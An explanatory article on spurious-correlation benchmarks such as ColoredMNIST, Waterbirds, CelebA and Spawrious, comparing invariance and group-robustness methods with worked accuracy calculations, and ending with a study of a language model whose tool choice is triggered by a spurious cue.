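# ColoredMNIST and other spurious correlation benchmarks, and why invariance methods fail when there are several spurious cues

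## Spurious correlations, environments and groups

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to assign labels to inputs, such as "cow" or "camel" to photographs. A spurious correlation is a relation between the label and an unwanted feature of the input, such as the background of the photograph, that helps the classifier during training but may mislead it afterwards. Researchers study the problem with benchmarks in which the unwanted feature predicts the label in the training data, but the relation is weaker, absent or reversed in the test data. ColoredMNIST, a 2019 benchmark of red and green handwritten digits, is among the simplest. It was introduced with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that compares data from several sources to keep only the features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. IRM and related methods are called invariance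 methods. Their rationale is clear when the data contain one unwanted feature, but much weaker when the data contain several.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual illustration of a spurious correlation is a thought experiment from the start of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). Someone trains a neural network on photographs of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low error but then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

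In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on three pictures of cows. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was missing from its top five labels for two pictures of cows by the sea. Three pictures are only an anecdote, but the paper also reports error rates for a classifier trained on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. The classifier's error rate was 19.06% on new images from the same camera locations and 41.04% on images from other locations in the same region. The mix of species was similar at both sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the gap. But lighting and camera type also change with the scenery, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the background.

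The failure follows from what ordinary training minimizes. Under empirical risk minimization (ERM), the training procedure looks for the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over all $n$ training examples pooled together:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its label, and $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The formula has no term that distinguishes the animal from the landscape.

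A small calculation makes the consequence concrete. Take equal numbers of cows and camels. Let the background match the animal in 90% of the pictures, and let the visible shape, which is often small or half hidden, point to the right animal in 80%, with the two kinds of error independent of each other. When shape and background disagree, the background is right with probability

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 0.69$$

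The rule with the fewest training errors therefore always follows the background. It is wrong on 10% of the training pictures, while a rule that uses only shape is wrong on 20%. In a place where the background matches the animal in only 10% of pictures, the background rule is wrong 90% of the time and the shape rule is still wrong 20% of the time.

Better shape information reduces this dependence but eliminates it only if shape determines the label in every picture. If shape were right in 95% of pictures, the best estimate of the label's probability would still add evidence from both features, with log-odds weights of about 2.9 for shape and 2.2 for background.

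Even then a real network may use the wrong feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would each have sorted these images perfectly, so the network could not have learned from them which rule the experimenters intended. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved.

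### The basic terms

The *core feature* is the feature the designer wants the classifier to use, here the shape of the animal. A *spurious cue*, here the grass, predicts the label in training, but the designer does not expect it to predict the label in the same way later. A *shortcut* is a spurious cue that a trained model relies on, so whether the grass is a shortcut depends on the model. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could then base its answer on how common pneumonia was there. The token was a shortcut, and the network's accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from new hospitals.

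*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper about predicting which algorithm will do best on a given problem, defines spurious features formally. It splits the input into $z_{\text{core}}$ and $z_{\text{spurious}}$, and requires that $z_{\text{spurious}}$ and the label $y$ be dependent given $z_{\text{core}}$ in training but independent given $z_{\text{core}}$ in deployment. The training condition makes the cue useful under ERM, because the cue carries information about the label that the core feature lacks. The deployment condition is narrower than common usage. In the calculation above, a background that matches the animal in 10% of pictures still carries plenty of information about the label, with the correlation reversed, yet most researchers would call it spurious.

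An *environment* is a labelled portion of the data collected or generated under one set of conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine cow pictures from two countries, with 80% of the cows on green pasture in one and 90% in the other. The *flip rate* of a binary feature is the probability that it disagrees with the label. If camels stand on sand in the same proportions, the background has a flip rate of 0.2 in the first country and 0.1 in the second, while the animal's shape has the same flip rate in both.

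Environment labels are easy to lose. The NIST handwriting data came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the standard digit dataset derived from it, shuffled the writers together so that the training and test data would be similar. Arjovsky and colleagues object that shuffling destroys information that could be used to identify which correlations are stable.

A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of label and cue values, such as cows on sand. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds on water and land backgrounds. Its 4,795 training images fall into four groups, and the smallest, water birds on land, has 56 images, or 1.2% of the total. An image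 network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst group. The average hides this failure because the rare groups contribute little to it.

Environments and groups divide the data in different ways. The pictures from one country form one environment, which contains all four groups (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, camels on sand) in its own proportions.

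### Two meanings of "spurious"

The definition of a spurious cue above comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. Statisticians have an older, causal meaning, in which two quantities correlate although neither causes the other. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) name two mechanisms that produce such a correlation between a label and some other property: confounding, in which both have a common cause, and selection, in which the way people gather the sample makes them correlate.

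The two meanings often agree, and *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) explains why. Suppose restaurant reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive review without making it positive, and the relation would reverse among reviewers who dislike pizza. The word "amazing" is much less likely to predict a negative review in any group. Correlations without a causal basis tend to depend on frequencies, which change from place to place more readily than mechanisms do.

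But a correlation can be spurious in either sense without being spurious in the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon drives both. That correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is stable, so a model could use night-time light to predict tides quite well.

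The opposite case matters more for the benchmarks. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a system in which a quantity $X_1$ causes the label $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ in $X_1$ and $Y$ differs between environments. The slope of the best line for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is 1 in every environment. Although $X_2$ is an effect of $Y$, it is an unreliable predictor of $Y$ because its slope changes with the environment. That slope is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is 0.95 when $\sigma^2$ is 10, 0.98 when it is 20, and 0.17 when it is 0.1.

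Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) write in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that machine-learning authors have come to apply "spurious" to any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. They object to this usage because, if the label causes the feature, the correlation has a causal explanation and is not spurious in the causal sense. The label generates the unstable features in their own mathematical model, so they call these features "environmental" instead. The objection also applies to ColoredMNIST, whose makers generated each digit's colour from its label.

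The objection seems right as a point about causal language, but it does not change the practical problem, since a classifier that relies on an unstable effect fails in the same way as one that relies on an unstable coincidence. From here on, "spurious" has the persistence meaning, however the cue is causally related to the label. This is also closer to how the field uses the word. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on the subject and recorded why spurious correlations were considered a problem. The reason was a failure to generalize in 44% of the papers and irrelevance to the task in 36%, with some papers in both categories. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used a causal definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still reports that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

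Defining a spurious correlation as one that will not persist has a drawback, because the definition then depends on somebody's expectations. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example that is awkward for this definition. The link between "president of the U.S." and one particular name will certainly break, yet a language model that had not learned it would be worse. Whether to remove a correlation depends on what the designer wants from the model as well as on how long the correlation will last.

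### Comparing environments, or balancing groups

Most remedies fall into two families, which require different information. An *invariance method* requires a record of which environment each example came from, but nobody has to label the spurious feature or even suspect it in advance. The method compares the environments and penalizes or discards features whose relation to the label differs between them. In the two-country example, it should discard the background, which agrees with the label 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other, and keep shape.

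A *group method* requires someone to identify the spurious cue, such as the background, and record it for at least some of the training pictures. The method then gives the rare groups more weight or assembles a balanced sample. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues studied, minimizes the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Deep feature reweighting refits only the last layer of a trained network on a small balanced set.

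Giving the four groups equal weight makes the background agree with the label exactly half the time, which is no better than chance. Reweighting environments cannot achieve this, because in any mixture of the two countries the background still agrees with the label between 80% and 90% of the time and remains useful for prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard technical conditions, training for the worst environment amounts to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. An invariance method has to infer from the difference between 80% and 90% what a group method learns from group labels.

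Balancing also has problems. Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious cue. With standard training, its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, the same as ERM's. The network had fitted almost every training image, so there was almost no loss left to reduce in any group. When they stopped training early, group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%. The need for group labels is a harder constraint. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several correction methods on small, heavily imbalanced image datasets. They conclude that this need makes many methods hard to use in practice, because manual annotation is often infeasible and an automated substitute performed poorly with complex features and very small groups.

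The two families have developed somewhat separately. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list invariant learning and group robustness as separate research areas, and Delzer and Bender complain that researchers mostly cite work from their own area.

### More than one cue

Everything so far has involved a single spurious cue, but photographs contain many. The cows may stand near fences and the camels near tents, the two sets of pictures may come from different cameras, and any of these differences may predict the label.

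Group methods become harder to apply as cues are added, because the number of groups is the number of labels multiplied by the number of values of each cue. Two labels and one binary cue make four groups, and a second binary cue makes eight. Ten binary cues make 2,048 groups, so a dataset the size of Waterbirds would have about two images per group on average. Someone would also have to identify and label all ten cues.

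Larger models do not clearly solve this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text descriptions. The rank correlation between number of parameters and performance was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general recognition test. The correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA, which has one spurious cue, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object correlate with the type of car. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. The second cue may not account for the whole drop, because the benchmarks differ in other ways too. For example, UrbanCars images are composites. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars better than the number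 of parameters did, with a correlation of 0.41.

There is no such simple count for invariance methods. They do not require anyone to list the cues, which seems to be an advantage when there are many. But two countries offer only one comparison, and several cues may differ between them at once, or one cue may differ while another stays the same. The question is whether a method that removes one spurious cue by comparing environments can still find the core feature when there are two or more, and if not, what further information it needs.

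## How ColoredMNIST is built

ColoredMNIST has one spurious cue, colour, and the rates at which shape and colour disagree with the label are chosen when the dataset is built. Unlike with photographs of cows, a reader can therefore calculate the accuracy a classifier should reach using shape, colour or both, and compare it with a trained network's accuracy.

### The 2019 recipe

Arjovsky and colleagues start from the greyscale digits of MNIST and turn them into a task with two labels. Each image goes through four steps:

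1. Assign a preliminary label from the digit: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which serves for both training and scoring.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments, and 0.9 in the test environment.
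4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A handwritten 7 in the training environment with colour flip rate 0.1 has the preliminary label 1. If step 2 flips it, the final label is 0. The colour code then stays at 0 with probability 0.9, so the digit is probably green. In that case, the classifier receives a green 7 labelled 0, and predicting 1 counts as an error. Among all the 7s in this environment, 67.5% are red with the label 1, 22.5% are green with the label 0, 7.5% are green with the label 1, and 2.5% are red with the label 0. In the test environment, a 7 with the final label 0 is red with probability 0.9.

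Nothing else differs between the environments, which have the same mix of digits and the same share of each label. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this makes the task easier than it could be. A method that matches each label's feature distribution across environments could in principle do as well as IRM here, but would fail if the mix of digits changed.

### What each rule should score

A rule that uses only shape predicts 1 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0 for the rest. It is right whenever step 2 does not change the label, which is 75% of the time in every environment.

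A rule that uses only colour predicts 1 for red and 0 for green. It is right whenever step 3 leaves the code unchanged, which is 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. If the two environments are the same size, its average training accuracy is 85%. In the test environment, it is right 10% of the time.

Combining shape with colour does not raise training accuracy above what colour gives alone. The two features predict different labels for 32.5% of the training images, made up of 21.25% where colour is right and 11.25% where shape is right. Colour is therefore right in about 65% of these cases, so the most accurate rule always predicts the label that colour indicates. Shape changes only the probability of that label. For example, the probability of label 1 is about 94% for a red 7 and 65% for a red 2. No rule can therefore be expected to score above 85% on new images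 from the training environments.

### Why the labels are noisy

Without the label noise added in step 2, shape would give the right label for every image, and ERM could reach zero training error without using colour. Colour is the better predictor only if the label noise rate exceeds the colour flip rate. The label noise rate is 25%, while the colour flip rate is 15% on average and 20% in the training environment where colour is less reliable.

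The order of the steps matters as well. Because the colour comes from the final label, it carries information about whether step 2 flipped that label, and shape carries none. If the makers had coloured each digit by its preliminary label instead, with the same flip rates, colour would agree with the final label in only

$$0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.25 = 67.5\%$$

of training images. It would also add nothing to what shape already tells, so the best rule under ERM would ignore it.

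Because of the noise, the training objective itself causes the failure. ERM would rely on colour even with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. In a benchmark without noise, the failure depends on which feature the network happens to learn, as it did with the stars and moons. The noise also narrows the range of accuracies, since guessing scores 50% and perfect use of shape only 75%.

### What trained networks scored

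Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged the results over ten runs. Networks trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment, where IRM reached 66.9%. When trained with ERM on greyscale copies of the images, a network could not use colour and reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test.

The greyscale result of 73.0% is close to the ideal 75%, and ordinary recognition errors would explain the difference. A network that puts a digit in the correct half with probability $a$ scores $0.25 + 0.5a$, so 73.0% corresponds to $a = 0.96$.

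The ERM result is further from the ideal figures of 85% and 10%, exceeding both. Chance variation over tens of thousands of images is far too small to explain a training score 2.4 points above the ceiling, so the network must have fitted the noise in individual training labels. Small networks can do this. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes three-layer networks trained to zero error on a two-class version with noisy labels. It is unclear from the published figures why the greyscale network shows no such effect.

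The same memorization may explain the test score, though Arjovsky and colleagues did not test this. A network that has learned exceptions for particular training digits will sometimes apply them to similar test digits and depart from the colour rule. These departures raise the score because the colour rule is usually wrong at test. Random departures on about 9% of the images would be enough to raise it from 10% to 17%.

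A later experiment fits this explanation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ran ERM on the same task with a convolutional network and got 10.0% test accuracy, exactly the score of the colour rule. They chose the training settings by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments, and memorization lowers that accuracy. When they chose the settings by accuracy on images from the test environment, ERM reached 30.0%. ERM's test accuracy on this task can therefore range from 10% to 30%, depending on the network and how the experimenter chooses the training settings.

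Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report yet another headline figure for ERM, 52.0%, because they hold out each of the three environments in turn and average the results. When the environment with flip rate 0.1 is held out, colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one remaining environment and 10% in the other, or 45% overall. When the environment with flip rate 0.2 is held out, colour agrees with the label in 50% of the images overall. Colour is a poor predictor in the pooled data in both cases, so ERM learns shape and scores 72.7% and 73.2%. Only holding out the environment with flip rate 0.9 tests whether ERM relies on colour, and there it scores about 10%. The average is therefore close to the 50% expected from guessing, although none of the three scores is.

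### Changing where the correlation comes from

In the original ColoredMNIST, the label determines the colour. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, call this the anti-causal version because the classifier predicts a cause from its effect. They argue that many datasets, such as human-labelled images, may not work this way, and they built three alternatives.

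Their covariate-shift version has no label noise, so shape determines the label completely. They colour each digit at random, then keep the image with a probability that depends on whether its colour matches its label. In one training environment, they keep matching images with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. These probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in the other training environment, and 0.1 and 0.9 at test. As a result, colour matches the label as often as in the original. ERM and IRM performed about equally well, as the paper's theory predicts when the relation between the whole image and the label is the same in every environment.

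In the confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped in step 2. Green marks a flipped label and red an unflipped one, but the colour is wrong with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. Colour alone barely predicts the label, because the two halves of the digits are about equally common. But a classifier can predict the label from the shape and reverse the prediction whenever the digit is green. This rule is right 90% or 80% of the time in training and 10% at test, so the harmful cue is a combination of colour and shape. The measured test error was about 0.7 for ERM. For IRM it was about 0.45, which is only slightly better than guessing. In the hybrid version, either the label or the label noise sets the colour, chosen at random for each image.

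Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, made part of the colour useful. They kept the red and green channels as the spurious cue and added a blue channel. The label has a 25% chance of being flipped when blue is off and a 75% chance when it is on. A classifier should therefore predict the label from the shape when blue is off and predict the opposite label when blue is on, which gives 75% accuracy in every environment. A rule that discards colour altogether and uses only shape can fall to 25%. ERM scored 17.6% in its worst environment, close to the 17.2% the paper reports for the original task.

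### Five classes and rare exceptions

Papers on group methods mostly use a different dataset under the same name. In *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), the classes are five pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), each with its own colour, and 99.5% of the training images have the colour of their class. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) still uses this version, with about 10,746 training images in each of the five groups whose colour matches the class and about 13 in each of the other twenty. In the test data, colour and class are unrelated.

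ERM scored 0.0% on the worst group and 20.1% on average, according to *Correct-N-Contrast*. That average is almost exactly what predicting from colour alone would get with five equally likely colours. Group DRO reached 78.5% on the worst group and 90.6% on average. The method of Garg and colleagues, which needs no group labels, reached 72.9% and 88.4%.

This recipe has no label-noise step, so shape could in principle classify every image. The network relies on colour anyway, probably because colour fits all but about 270 of the 54,000 training images. The task also seems to be hard for the remedies because there are so few exceptions. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) varied the share of matching colours. When that share was below 95%, the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting was close to that of a network trained on data with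 no spurious correlation.

*Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (Joshi, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced SpuCoMNIST, which has the same five classes and 99.5% matching but puts the colour in the background. Experimenters can adjust the size of the coloured patch, how much its position varies, the share of wrong labels, and the amount of noise on the digit. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ERM, group DRO and group balancing, which draws the same number of images from each group.

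| Setting | ERM | Group DRO | Group balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 97.0% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Medium patch | 66.0% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Large patch | 0.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% |
| Large patch, 0.1% wrong labels | 0.0% | 56.9% | 64.2% |
| Large patch, 20% noise on the digit | 0.0% | 67.2% | 78.0% |

ERM has no difficulty when the colour patch is small, even though colour predicts the class as well as it does when the patch is large. So how easily a network can learn a cue matters as much as how well the cue predicts the class.

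Even a small share of wrong labels matters here because the rare groups are so small, although a quarter of the labels in the original ColoredMNIST are wrong by design. A mislabelled image keeps the background of its true class, so it lands in one of the rare groups of another class. Each rare group holds about 0.125% of a class. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong and the errors spread evenly, about one image in six in each rare group has a wrong label. Group methods then give these images the same extra weight as the correctly labelled exceptions.

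### Scores from different versions

Authors call several of these datasets "Colored MNIST" or "CMNIST" and cite the 2019 paper for them. Another variant, from *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021), has five classes, either all even or all odd digits, and keeps the 25% label noise. The ideal scores differ widely:

| Version | Classes | Label noise | Colour matches label in training | Shape rule at test | Colour rule at test |
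|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 25% | 80% and 90% | 75% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 2 | none | 80% and 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Confounded | 2 | 25% | about 50% | 75% | about 50% |
| Five digit pairs | 5 | none | 99.5% | 100% | 20% |
| Five even or odd digits | 5 | 25% | adjustable | 75% | adjustable |

Accuracies on different versions of ColoredMNIST are not comparable. For example, 74% is close to the maximum on the original but mediocre on the covariate-shift version. Even benchmarks built the same way are not comparable if their test data differ. The five digit pairs and SpuCoMNIST with a large patch both have a spurious cue that matches the label in 99.5% of training images, and ERM has a worst-group accuracy of 0.0% on both. But its reported average accuracy is 20.1% on the digit pairs and 99.5% on SpuCoMNIST, probably because the SpuCoMNIST average weights the groups as in the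 training data, where a classifier that uses only the background is almost always right.

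## How background and attribute benchmarks are built, and what their scores measure

We can calculate what each rule should score on ColoredMNIST, but its digits are very different from the images most classifiers handle. Work on group methods therefore relies heavily on photographs in which the background or an attribute of a person predicts the label. Benchmark designers control less of what appears in these photographs, so it is harder to tell from a score which features a network has learned.

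### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting each bird out of an existing set of photographs, using outlines supplied with the data, and pasting it onto a new scene. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land.

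A rule that uses only the background is therefore right for 95% of the training images. But Waterbirds has no deliberate label noise, so a classifier that recognized every species would do better, and the training objective does not force ERM to rely on the background. The network that scored 60.0% on the worst group of test images classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It fitted these exceptions without learning enough about waterbirds to recognize new ones in a forest.

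A strong penalty on large weights stops the network from fitting every image, and ERM and group DRO then differ in which images they get wrong. ERM's accuracy was only 35.7% on the worst training group and 21.3% on the worst test group, compared with 97.5% and 84.6% for group DRO. After a wider search over training settings, worst-group test accuracy was 63.7% for ERM and 91.4% for group DRO.

Unlike the training set, the Waterbirds validation and test sets show half of each kind of bird on water and half on land. This gives the groups that are rare in training enough images for a usable estimate of accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, however, they weight each group by its share of the training data, so the rare groups barely affect the average.

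The balanced validation set in Waterbirds makes it easier to choose training settings, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that a skewed set would make the choice harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, because a hospital with scarce and biased data could not avoid it. They found that having so few of the rare examples made the choice of settings unreliable. Waterbirds scores therefore depend on a balanced validation set that many users would not have.

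Scores also depend on what the network learned beforehand. Joshi and colleagues ran the same methods with a pretrained network and with one that started from random weights. Without pretraining, worst-group accuracy fell from 85.7% to 50.7% for group DRO and from 90.6% to 50.8% for deep feature reweighting, and no method in the comparison exceeded 51.9%. The drop is not surprising with fewer than 5,000 training images, but it means that a high score may reflect only better use of features the network already had.

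### CelebA

CelebA did not require pasting images together because its photographs were already annotated with attributes, from which Sagawa and colleagues picked hair colour and gender. The correlation between the two was already present in the photographs, and it is structured differently from the one in Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
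| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 1% |

Gender alone is a poor predictor of blond hair in CelebA. Labelling every woman blond and every man not blond would be right for only 55% of the training images, while labelling nobody blond would be right for 85%. Gender is useful when combined with the hair's appearance. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so when the hair colour is hard to judge, a network that minimizes average error should be much less likely to predict "blond" for a man than for a woman. The shortcut therefore biases predictions in doubtful cases, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds could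 use the background and ignore the bird entirely.

Using existing photographs also limits what the experimenter can measure. Sagawa and colleagues could not create more photographs of blond men, so they could not balance the CelebA test set as they did for Waterbirds. They estimated the sampling error of group DRO's best worst-group score on CelebA, 88.9%, at 2.3 points, compared with 1.1 points for its best score on Waterbirds.

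The photographs may contain other cues, such as make-up. In a supplementary experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO without the gender labels, using five other attributes instead: lipstick, which is related to gender, and eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. Combined with the class label, these make 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. So labels for a related attribute can replace labels for the real cue with a moderate loss of accuracy. But they measured accuracy on the original four groups, so the experiment does not show whether the network used any of the other attributes as a shortcut.

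### Spawrious

Generated images give researchers some of the control that found photographs lack. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious* by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of dogs from prompts that specified breed, location, fur colour, pose and time of day. They then ran a captioning model and kept only images whose captions contained important words such as "dog". The dataset has 152,064 images of four breeds (bulldog, dachshund, labrador and corgi) in six locations (beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow).

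In the one-to-one versions, each breed is paired with its own background during training. The hardest version pairs bulldogs with jungle, dachshunds with mountains, labradors with snow and corgis with desert. These pairings cover 97% of the images in one training environment and 87% in the other, and the remaining dogs of every breed are on a beach. In the test data, each breed appears only on a background that was paired with another breed, such as bulldogs in the mountains, so a classifier that predicts the breed from the background alone gets every test image wrong.

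Lynch and colleagues intend the change from 97% to 87% to signal to methods such as IRM that the correlation is spurious, but the change affects only how often each background occurs, not the relation between background and breed. In both environments, every dog in a jungle is a bulldog, and a dog on a beach is equally likely to be any of the four breeds. Testing for a stable relation to the label therefore gives no grounds for rejecting the background. In ColoredMNIST, by contrast, a red digit has the label 1 in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other.

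The scores partly fit this analysis. With ResNet-50, a standard image network, mean accuracy over the three one-to-one versions was 75.1% for ERM, 75.6% for IRM and 83.5% for CORAL. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the means and covariances of the network's features, so it can respond when a background becomes more or less common. However, MMD-AAE, which also matches feature distributions, reached only 75.6%.

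The many-to-many versions link a pair of breeds to a pair of backgrounds. The hardest one looks like this:

| Breed | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Beach | Snow | Desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | Beach | Snow | Desert, mountain |
| Labrador | Mountain | Desert | Beach, snow |
| Corgi | Mountain | Desert | Beach, snow |

A network can use the background to pick the pair of breeds and the dog's shape to choose within the pair. This strategy classifies every image correctly in both training environments and every image incorrectly at test. Again, comparing the training environments doesn't reveal the problem, because in both of them every dog on a beach or snow background is a bulldog or a dachshund.

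With ResNet-50, the six methods that Lynch and colleagues tested in 2023 scored between 54.4% and 68.9% on this version, with ERM at 58.7% and IRM at 60.9%. All six reached 98% to 99% on new images from the training environments. The ranking of the methods changed with the network. Averaged over all versions, MMD-AAE scored highest with the smaller ResNet-18, but with ResNet-50 it was almost level with ERM, which scored lowest. Lynch and colleagues chose the "easy" and "hard" versions by how well ERM did on them, and they offer no theory of why some are harder.

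Many-to-many links make the pattern of correlation more complicated, but they do not add a second type of cue. Location is the only variable in Spawrious that is deliberately linked to breed; fur colour, pose and time of day vary without any intended link. A preprocessing step that kept only the dog would therefore break all the intended links at once. If the bulldogs also wore red collars, the same step would keep the collars, and the network could use them instead. Lynch and colleagues leave cues other than backgrounds to future work.

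Joshi and colleagues criticize Waterbirds, CelebA and Spawrious for having only one spurious feature, which is easy to learn. Their alternative, SpuCoAnimals, is a large set of ImageNet photographs with four classes and two different spurious correlations. They report that existing methods were not very effective on it at finding the groups or reducing the errors. UrbanCars also has two spurious cues, both tied to the same label.

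### A cue that triggers the wrong tool

The same design can test decisions other than the choice of a label. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers and leaving it to learn when a tool is useful.

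The training set had 500 factual questions, where search helps, and 500 math questions, where Python helps. Yang and colleagues added a cue to every question of one type and to none of the other. One cue was a made-up web-index reference placed before each factual question. In training, this reference predicted the type of question perfectly, but it had no bearing on whether a question needed a search.

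They then added the cue to mathematical test questions and compared the model's behaviour with and without it. This measures the cue's effect more directly than worst-group accuracy does, because the two versions of each question differ only in the cue. The table gives the share of search calls without and with the cue on questions from DeepMath, which supplied the training questions, and GSM8K, which was not used in this training.

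| Cue on the factual training questions | DeepMath | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index reference | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Instruction on how to format the answer | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| Tag with the word "reference" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

When the training questions contained no cue, adding one at test time raised the share of search calls by at most 1.8 points. The learned effect would be easy to miss in an ordinary evaluation, because on GSM8K the web-index reference raised search calls by 39.2 points but lowered final-answer accuracy by only 1.4 points, from 84.4% to 83.0%.

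The reverse experiment did not produce a shortcut. Yang and colleagues added code-like cues, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, to the mathematical training questions, then checked whether the cues triggered needless Python calls on factual questions. These calls rose by at most about five points, and they rose by similar amounts when the model had not seen the cues in training. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to how well the model learned each task. Its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions during training but hardly changed on the mathematical ones, so it never learned a reliable use of Python that it could associate with a cue.

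A second control also suggests that the cue's meaning matters. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the model had learned to search. The competence explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from two kinds of question and one model, with one run per condition. A stronger test would vary competence while keeping the tool fixed.

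The strength of the correlation also mattered. For the answer-format cue, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cued training questions that were factual. Search calls on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points when the share was 100%, by 11.7 points at 80% and not at all at 70%. ColoredMNIST also has a threshold. Because of its label noise, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape once colour matches the label in more than 75% of the training images.

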